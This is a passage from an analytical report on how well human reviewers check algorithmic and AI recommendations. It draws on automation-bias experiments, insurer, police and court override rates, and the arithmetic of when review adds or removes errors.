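Two other reading studies found that experience gave stronger protection against deferring to the AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without the AI and only 23.3% of the time with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at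 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar difference among radiologists in training. Misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on cancerous cases, while the accuracy of trainees who had completed a rotation in breast imaging remained stable.

In these studies, experience means practice at the task the machine performs. A loan officer who has processed thousands of applications may have learned much less from them, because the officer doesn't find out which refused applicants would have repaid (the "selective labels" problem).

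### Caseworkers and doctors with chatbots

Recent experiments have used settings closer to public administration. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers who help people apply for benefits at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about eligibility for food assistance. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had fixed these suggestions in advance so that their accuracy ranged from 53% to 100% across caseworkers.

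To measure the effect of a wrong suggestion, the researchers compared answers to the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers had been shown one.

| Questions | Correct answers with a wrong suggestion | With no suggestion | With a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 29.7% | 75% | 85.4% |
| Medium | 22.2% | 53.9% | 79.1% |
| Hard | 13.2% | 22.4% | 67.7% |
| All 35 | 18.5% | 38% | 72.9% |

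The clearest evidence of deference comes from the easy questions. Three-quarters of caseworkers' answers to these were correct without help, but fewer than a third were correct when the chatbot was wrong. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but accuracy also fell sharply on the medium questions.

The control group also lets us measure separately how much right suggestions helped and how much wrong ones hurt, which was not possible in the mammogram study. Over all 35 questions, accuracy was about 54 percentage points higher with a right suggestion than with a wrong one. Compared with the control group, right suggestions raised accuracy by about 35 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 19.

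The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04), and they reported following it about 70% of the time whatever its quality. This does not fit well with the idea that people defer because they have learned that a particular system is reliable. These caseworkers seem to have already been willing to agree with chatbots in general. Gosciak and colleagues also found that years of experience made little difference to the caseworkers' scores.

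The caseworkers advise applicants but do not decide claims. They were asked not to look anything up, and they typically spent 37 seconds on a question, about the same as the control group. An official who can open the policy manual, and has a reason to, might catch more of the errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could look things up and consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

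Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Both groups received correct advice on three of the six cases, so the difference on the three cases where the advice was flawed was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, although nobody required them to.

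The result is relevant to the EU AI Act's training requirement for reviewers, because these doctors had taken a course and still made more mistakes when the advice was wrong. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

### Do written explanations make people more careful?

Explanations might help a reviewer find the flaw in a recommendation. Several laws on human review seem to rely on this, because they require reviewers to understand or interpret the output. Explanations are now easy to provide, because a language model can write a fluent rationale for any recommendation.

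Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested deference to AI recommendations in a real competition. Working with MIT Solve, which funds social ventures, the team from Harvard Business School and other institutions recruited 228 evaluators, including 72 experts. The evaluators decided which of 48 proposals for improving access to health care should advance. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: alone, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with that recommendation and a written rationale.

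Evaluators who had a model's recommendation were nine percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those who worked alone. On factual criteria, also seeing the model's rationale made no difference to how often they followed the recommendation. On criteria that called for judgment, those who saw a rationale followed the model 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only its recommendation. Experts were no less likely than the others to follow the model.

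Evaluators agreed with the model in about 75% of cases when they saw its recommendation and 54% when they did not, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's summary of a later version of the study. So more than two-thirds of that agreement would have happened without the AI.

The reported effect on the quality of decisions changed between versions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reported that evaluators with AI did better than those without it, and that rationales added nothing. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) describes the later version, in which bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales made evaluators more likely to follow wrong advice to reject, so they turned down more proposals that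 the researchers' panel of experts would have advanced. Advice counted as wrong if the panel disagreed with it, which is a weaker standard than a known diagnosis or an eligibility rule.

The team also tracked how evaluators used the mouse. Those who clicked more while considering a recommendation to reject on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially if it came with a rationale. That could mean close reading exposes mistakes, or that people who already doubt a recommendation look for reasons to overrule it.

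*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026) reports a second experiment with similar results. Participants saw an AI's predictions with written explanations that varied in how persuasive they were. The explanations made people rely more on the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong, and didn't meaningfully improve accuracy over the prediction alone. The researchers note that explanations listing which inputs mattered most have typically had the same result.

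People may defer partly because checking an explanation can be as much work as doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier reading comprehension experiment in which people could check an AI's answer by reading the passage or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, and people tended to accept the answer. People engage more with an explanation that is simpler than the task. For example, someone reviewing a loan refusal can check "income below £18,000" against a payslip more quickly than they can check three paragraphs about the applicant's overall financial resilience.

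### Distrust and selective adherence

People can also trust a machine too little. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a few mistakes. Logg and colleagues found the reverse in 2019, a preference for an algorithm's judgment over a person's that they called algorithm appreciation. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) associates appreciation with analytical and predictive tasks, where people see machines as more objective or consistent. People are more reluctant to accept a machine's moral decisions, because they think it lacks empathy and moral understanding.

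The same people can show both aversion and automation bias. When the chatbot in the Los Angeles experiment was always right, caseworkers could have scored 100% by copying it, but they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. They rejected correct suggestions on questions they couldn't answer alone, and when the chatbot was wrong, they followed it on questions they could have answered. A lender that told its officers to be more sceptical might therefore raise both the catch rate and the false-override rate.

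Other experiments have found little influence of any kind. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes one in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and could revise their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice. They did so in only 7% of cases.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction about a person along with other information that cast doubt on it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

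Skitka and colleagues compared people who had a machine with people who had no aid, while the Dutch experiments compared a machine's advice with a person's. The Dutch design would show no automation bias if people followed bad advice from both equally often. The experiments are therefore evidence that officials don't defer to an algorithm more than to a person, but a loan officer may still follow a wrong score as readily as a wrong note from a colleague.

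Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, which is following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person's group. In their second experiment, with 904 members of the public, participants did this whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Selective adherence could produce discrimination that auditors would miss if they checked only the algorithm. Even if the algorithm's errors fell equally on every group, reviewers could correct them for some groups and let them stand for others.

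The civil servants did not show the same pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because they relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might fade as officials forget the scandal, but a single experiment can't separate the scandal's effect from that of other differences between civil servants and the public.

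### From experiments to real decisions

Officials differ from most experimental participants in how much time they have, what they know and what happens if they are wrong. Each of these differences could make officials either more or less likely to defer to a machine's recommendation. A benefits officer may be able to telephone a claimant, which the caseworkers in Los Angeles could not do, but may also have hundreds of claims waiting.

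Errors are also rarer in most real systems than in these experiments. Researchers made 30% of the later suggestions wrong in the mammogram study and put errors into half of the cases in the Pakistan trial. Frequent errors give participants more chances to become suspicious, so the experiments may understate how much people defer to a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases. They could also overstate deference, because some participants may have trusted the researchers not to mislead them, while staff who use a tool every day can learn where it tends to fail.

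A sense of professional responsibility might make people less likely to defer to a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with a similar sample of the public and found the cadets less susceptible to automation bias. The researchers attribute the difference to training in decision-making and AI. But the cadets had chosen a military career and the academy had selected them, so they may have differed from the public before training began.

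Evidence from medical practice is also less worrying than the vignettes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations that checked whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. The researchers did little better than chance when they tried to tell from the clinical notes which doctors had its help. They also found no significant differences in the diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about how the doctors would handle a wrong assessment, because a comparison of all the notes could miss a few harmful cases of deference.

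The strongest challenge to the laboratory findings comes from research on judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed studies of courts, mostly in the United States, where judges see a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. They found that judges often overrule these tools and concluded that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. In Virginia, a sentencing tool lost influence over time, the opposite of what one would expect if judges were gradually learning to let it decide.

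However, judges have unusual advantages as reviewers. They can hear from both sides, see facts that the tool does not use, and decide in public under their own names. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also caution that the best studies cover only a few tools. A claims officer working through a queue sorted by software may have only the software's summary and a few minutes for each file. These conditions are closer to those in which the Los Angeles caseworkers made mistakes by following the chatbot.

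## How often do reviewers at work change the result?

Few organisations publish how often their staff change a system's output. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", still lists the frequency of overrides as something for researchers to survey. Most of the evidence comes from journalists, lawsuits, campaigners and a few official figures. In the public agencies for which figures exist, staff changed at most about 5% of outputs, while American judges depart from risk scores much more often. These rates don't show whether the reviewers did a good job.

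### Why an override rate is hard to interpret

Suppose the hypothetical lender's staff review all 10,000 applications and change 100 outputs, an override rate of 1%. If the model was wrong in exactly those 100 cases, the review was perfect. If it was wrong in 1,000 cases, the staff missed at least 900 errors and may be rubber-stamping. The same 100 overrides could also have increased the number of errors by changing outputs that were correct.

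| Model's wrong outputs | What the 100 overrides did | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Corrected 100 errors | 0 |
| 100 | Changed 100 right outputs to wrong ones | 200 |
| 1,000 | Corrected 100 errors | 900 |
| 1,000 | Corrected 10 errors and added 90 | 1,080 |

The last row is roughly the result staff would get by reversing the outputs in 100 randomly chosen files, because one output in ten was wrong before review.

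The override rate equals the system's error rate times the catch rate, plus the share of correct outputs times the false-override rate. One published override rate isn't enough to work out all three unknown rates, but it puts an upper limit on the catch rate if the error rate is known. Reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of outputs they change, so the catch rate is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If they override 1% of outputs and 10% of outputs are wrong, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. A low override rate is therefore strong evidence of poor review if someone has shown independently that the system is often wrong. A high override rate is weaker evidence of good review, because the changes may be mistakes.

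To measure the error rate, the lender could ask an experienced officer to decide a random sample of files again without seeing the model's output. The sample must include files that the staff left unchanged. Out of 200 unchanged files, the officer should find about 18 errors in the third row of the table and none in the first. Because of selective labels, an "error" in a refusal can only mean a decision that a careful second reader would not have made.

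The lender also needs to know which outputs the staff saw. If they review only the 4,000 refusals and change 100, they have changed 2.5% of the outputs they reviewed but only 1% of all outputs. Finally, it needs to know what information the staff had and how long they spent on each file. A very short time per file can sometimes rule out a real review, even when the override rate is unknown.

### Cigna's batch denials

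Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, uses software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. If the codes don't match, a company doctor signs the denial.

In 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had used this process to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's dashboards that year allowed four minutes to decide whether to approve treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica report republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Some of the company's doctors complained that four minutes was too short. At that pace, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours instead of about 100.

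Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One said it took about ten seconds to sign 50. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. ProPublica did not report an override rate, but it saw a spreadsheet listing how many PxDx cases each doctor had handled, and the former doctors said these were all denials. Their account suggests that overrides were rare or didn't happen.

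Cigna rejects this description. It says on its website that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims PxDx checks are paid automatically, and that patients have already had the treatment when their claims are checked. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna also says that a physician individually reviews each claim with mismatched codes and receives no more than 50 at a time. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

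Cigna's case is strongest if the only question is whether two codes match. A computer rarely gets that wrong, so a doctor would have little to correct and would need little time. But a claim can fail the match and still deserve payment. ProPublica reports that Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a blood test. Cigna refused to pay because the test was "not medically necessary", although the result confirmed the deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying he had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and decided the test had been necessary. Even if the software matched the codes correctly, someone had to read the record to see that the refusal was wrong.

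Six patients are named in a lawsuit against Cigna that began in California in 2023. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case go ahead. The judge wrote that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even oversee the software. A judge has to treat the patients' allegations as true at that stage, so the order did not establish that Cigna's doctors had failed to review claims.

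The same judge did find, on the evidence before him, that the claims of three of the six patients had never gone through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had testified in writing that patients receive a separate letter after a PxDx denial, and that Cigna had no such letters for these three. The patients argued that the company routinely hides its use of the software but offered no evidence. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and noted that the judge had dismissed all of the patients' claims for unpaid benefits. The rest of the case concerns how the company handles insurance claims.

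By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and two of the patients were still pursuing the case. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), lawyers for both sides proposed an October 29 deadline for the patients to ask to represent a wider class. They were still questioning witnesses, and the existing schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027.

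### UnitedHealth's predicted lengths of stay

UnitedHealth, another large insurer, has a subsidiary, naviHealth, that uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how many days of nursing-facility care patients will need after leaving hospital. The tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others. In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it had used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment to end coverage for people in private Medicare plans. The company denies this. A spokesperson for Optum, its health-services business, said that the tool guides care planning and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of each plan, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

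Even if staff make every decision, their employer can discourage them from departing from the prediction. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the health news site STAT, based on internal documents, that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, adds in the newsletter *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that staff who missed this 2023 target risked discipline.

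For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had almost no room for judgment. If it applied to an average over many patients, staff could depart from individual predictions as long as longer stays offset shorter ones. Determining which was the case would require knowing how managers calculated the target and comparing the predicted and actual dates for each patient.

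The families may get some of that evidence. In March 2026 the judge handling disclosure ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) also covers the pay, performance evaluations and discipline of the staff who recommend how long care should last, and the work of the company's internal AI review board. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the tool's source code or data. The judge postponed the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

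Her order cites a 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This figure is stronger evidence than a claim in a lawsuit, but it doesn't show that the tool caused the rise, because UnitedHealth may have changed other policies at the same time. It also doesn't show how often staff departed from a prediction. The "90% error rate" often quoted in coverage of the case is an allegation, and Potter explains that it comes only from denials that patients appealed.

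Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to September 18, 2026, includes no ruling on whether UnitedHealth broke its promises to members. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until December 31 to ask to represent a class and set an approximate trial-ready date of December 6, 2027. The court has since issued more scheduling orders, so these dates may have changed. Neither American court has yet ruled on whether the company's reviewers had a real role, as the Amsterdam court did in the Uber drivers' case.

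### Job centres, police and prisons

Public agencies have disclosed more about override rates. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person using a computer, and the software scored each piece of information from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. The software put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin. Clerks could change the profile, but reportedly did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

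A government evaluation of the profiling suggests that staff may leave an output alone for reasons other than confidence in it. *Poland*, by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, reports that 44% of local job centres in the evaluation considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. These answers don't prove that the profiles were wrong, since a tool can be accurate and still useless.

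The government also kept the scoring rules secret, as *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes, and a clerk who doesn't know how an answer affects the score can't easily identify a mistake. In *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) traced discrepancies between the law on job support and the algorithm that put it into practice, so a clerk who followed the tool could misapply the law.

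The low override rate might also understate clerks' influence. HIIG notes that the question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22 preset answers. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have chosen a different answer during the interview. Nobody would have counted this as an override, so override statistics can't show whether it happened.

Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the profiling in the Constitutional Court, and GISWatch describes the challenge as successful. But the main objection was that parliament should have specified in law what data the tool could use. The case did not settle whether the clerks' reviews were adequate.

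In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. At the lowest risk levels, officers check on her from time to time, and at the highest she gets an alarm button and closer protection. Officers can raise the level if they think she is in more danger than the system estimated.

Reviewers usually keep the automated result. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an audit by a Spanish non-profit group, reports that police officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. Officials gave the New York Times about the same figure for an investigation that The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the figure to a 2014 study. All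 three reports may therefore be repeating one old measurement, and officers' habits could have changed since.

According to the Star, about 8% of the women whom the algorithm rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those it rated at low risk, reported being harmed again. The paper also cites a judicial review of 98 killings, in which 55 of the victims had been rated at negligible or low risk.

These numbers are alarming, but they don't show how many scores the officers should have changed. If 14 in 100 women at "low" risk suffer further harm, the score may be accurate and the label misleading, or police may need to protect women at that level better. A review of killings also leaves out the women with low scores who were not attacked. To judge the officers, an investigator would need to find out what they knew on the day of the assessment, such as whether the man had threatened to kill the woman,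 and decide whether it should have led them to raise the level.

Eticas could not examine this from inside the system because the ministry never took up its offer of a free, confidential audit. In 2021, Eticas instead began an external audit with a foundation that supports survivors of domestic violence (Eticas, 2024). Only 35% of the women knew their risk score, and a woman who doesn't know that the police consider her low-risk has no reason to tell them what the score has missed.

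Catalonia's prison service uses a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend, and staff use its results when they advise on leave and parole. Staff can change the risk level, but Spanish press reports say they do so in only a few percent of cases. As with VioGén, so few changes could mean that the tool is nearly always right or that staff miss many of its errors. Any errors about prisoners who stay inside are also hidden, because no one can observe whether they would have reoffended if released (the selective labels problem).

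### When the reviewer doesn't know why

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a model to pick out applications for closer checks. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) notes that the model's criteria included nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked the flagged files were not told why the model had chosen them.

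An official in this position can look for problems in a file but can't assess whether it was flagged for a good reason. If a form lacks a signature, the official may assume that's why it was flagged, when in fact the applicant's nationality raised the score. If officials had cleared 60% of the flagged files, their review would have looked vigorous and independent, but foreign parents would still have faced more checks than Dutch parents with equally complete forms. Nobody would have noticed missing signatures in the files that the model didn't flag.

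The UK Home Office uses a tool that recommends which immigration cases its enforcement staff should pursue. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about the tool and says that officials have to write an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. The Home Office says that staff review every recommendation.

Both statements can be true. An official may look at each case and still accept a doubtful recommendation because disagreeing takes longer. This would fit the data-labelling experiment, in which people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. But the campaigners' point is about how the tool works, and without an override rate or a sample of cases, it is unclear how much the extra step affects decisions.

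### Judges who depart from the score

American judges are the main exception to these low rates, as they often overrule pretrial risk scores, according to the research on courts in the previous section. Kentucky offers a useful comparison with the Home Office. Since 2011, its judges have had to consider a risk score when they set bail, and to give a reason if they demand money from someone rated low or moderate risk. Many have demanded it anyway, so having to give a reason doesn't always make people agree with a machine.

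Part of the explanation may be that judges can consider more than the risk that the score estimates, such as how serious the charge is or what a lawyer has just said in court about the defendant's family. If a judge accepts that a defendant is unlikely to flee but still sets bail because the alleged crime was violent, the decision counts as an override in the statistics even though the judge found no error in the score. Loan officers have less freedom to do this because their employer wants them to assess the same thing the model estimates.

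Reviewers who often override recommendations can also treat groups unequally. Kazim and Tomlinson describe research by Alex Albright, who found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the tool's recommendation and set harsher bail conditions for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The gap arose partly because judges in counties with larger white populations were more receptive to the recommendations, and partly because individual judges departed from them more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for white defendants at the same level.

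A single statewide figure would hide this. Suppose judges override the recommendation and impose harsher conditions on 40 of 100 Black defendants and 30 of 100 similar white defendants. The combined override rate is 35%, seven times the rate for VioGén, and someone who saw only that figure might conclude that judges think independently and carefully about each case. The ten-point gap appears only when someone breaks the figure down by race and by whether the judge made the conditions harsher or more lenient.

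## Does adding a reviewer make decisions more accurate or fairer?

Reviewers make a system more accurate only if they correct more errors than they add. In experiments, a person working with a machine usually does better than the person alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Most bail judges in one large American city made release decisions less accurate by overriding an algorithm. The best evidence for review comes from a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff often did not follow scores that a software fault had distorted.

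The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, so even a conscientious reviewer does not meet that standard if they add more errors than they correct.

### The break-even point

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the reviewers' catch rate and *f* their false-override rate. After review, the share of decisions that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

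The first term is the errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the right outputs that they change to wrong ones. The sum is smaller than *e* only if

*c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

For a yes-or-no decision, this means that more than half of all overrides have to be corrections.

The hypothetical lender's model is wrong in 10% of cases, so the required ratio of catch rate to false-override rate is nine. A catch rate of 30% and a false-override rate of 2% reduce errors, as in the earlier example. If the false-override rate is 5%, reviewers still correct 300 errors but add 450, and the total rises from 1,000 to 1,150. This can happen even if staff aren't careless, since they would still leave 95 of every 100 correct outputs unchanged.

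More accurate systems are harder to improve by review. The last column shows how low the false-override rate must be for review to improve accuracy if reviewers catch 30% of errors.

| System's error rate | Catch rate must exceed false-override rate by a factor of | Highest false-override rate that avoids adding errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 19 | 1.6% |
| 2% | 49 | 0.6% |
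| 1% | 99 | 0.3% |

Suppose the lender buys a better model that is wrong in only 2% of cases. Its staff still correct 30% of the model's errors and wrongly override 2% of its correct decisions, the same rates that used to reduce errors. They now correct 60 of the 200 errors but add 196, which raises the total to 336. The staff's rates might also change. They might override less often once they learned how good the model was, or catch fewer errors because the remaining ones were harder to spot.

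### When some errors cost more than others

The formula counts all errors equally, but a wrong refusal hurts the applicant and a wrong approval mostly hurts the lender. The lender's original model wrongly refuses 600 people and wrongly approves 400. A reviewer who overturns a refusal either corrects a wrong refusal or creates a wrong approval. The table uses a catch rate of 30% and a false-override rate of 5%. Each of its last two columns gives one kind of error triple weight.

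| What staff review | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals | All errors | Wrong refusals count triple | Wrong approvals count triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 2,200 | 1,800 |
| Every application | 700 | 450 | 1,150 | 2,550 | 2,050 |
| Refusals only | 420 | 570 | 990 | 1,830 | 2,130 |

Reviewing only refusals makes decisions slightly more accurate, although the same staff make them less accurate when they review every application. The model is wrong in 15% of its refusals but in less than 7% of its approvals. Review therefore improves accuracy only if the catch rate (the share of wrong decisions that staff correct) is more than about 5.7 times the false-override rate (the share of right decisions that they overturn) for refusals, and more than 14 times for approvals. The staff's catch rate is six times their false-override rate, which is enough for refusals but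 not for approvals.

If a wrong refusal is three times as bad as a wrong approval, the required ratio for refusals falls to about 1.9, and reviewing them is clearly worthwhile. The lender may consider wrong approvals worse, because it can lose the whole loan when a borrower defaults but only some profit when it turns away a good customer. If wrong approvals are three times as bad, reviewing refusals does more harm than good. A legal right to have a refusal reviewed can therefore be good policy even if it costs the lender money and barely changes the number of errors.

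When a system produces an estimate, its errors also vary in size. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Sele and Chugunova, describes an experiment in which 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted how well other people had done on a maths test. The students read short personal profiles and could use estimates from a statistical model or from other people. When they could adjust an estimate, their changes made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust estimates with larger errors, and tended to change them by less when they did, so a reviewer who behaved this way would be least useful when the system's errors were largest.

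### People and machines together in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is also how most mandatory review works.

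The team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find experiments and extract the results, and will keep adding new experiments. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Both analyses use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results vary. A positive number means that people and AI did better together.

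| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The first row is relevant to an organisation deciding whether to give its staff an AI tool. A law on human review usually adds a person to a machine, so the relevant comparison is between the pair and the machine alone. The 2024 analysis found that the result depends heavily on whether the person or the AI performs better alone. The pair outperformed both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

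Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design and similar participants for different tasks. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

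On this evidence, review helps most when the model is worse than the person checking it. A lender might still use such a model because it is cheap and fast. But if a lender automated because its model was more accurate than its loan officers, having the officers check every output would probably make its decisions worse.

Results varied widely between experiments. In the 2024 analysis, there was an average loss of 0.27 for decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options, and an average gain of 0.19 for creative tasks such as writing, though the gain could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, and leaving out eight with unusual results shrinks the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. The researchers also checked only small samples of the AI agents' work, so the agents may have misread some papers.

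The two analyses differ on whether explanations help. The first found that they made no significant difference, while the second, by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people gained more when the AI's advice came with an explanation. That gain was measured against people working alone, so it could come from following good advice more often rather than from catching more bad advice.

People and machines can do better together if they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, in which groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models. However, the researchers pooled diagnoses from several people and machines, whereas a reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may adopt its mistakes instead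 of making different ones.

### Bail judges and the algorithm

Most experiments use simplified tasks, but courts provide evidence about real decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm estimated the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

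Comparing judges with the algorithm is difficult because some judges are stricter than others. A judge who releases few people may see little misconduct even if she is poor at telling who is risky. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

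Nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if released, which is called the "selective labels" problem. But defendants arrested at the same time and place came before different judges more or less at random, so the judges saw similar people. Some judges released nearly everyone, and the defendants they released gave a good idea of how the whole group would behave. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

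The judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, but that estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be much lower.

Of the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that the figure would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. If that estimate is right, the defendants kept in jail were on average less risky than those released.

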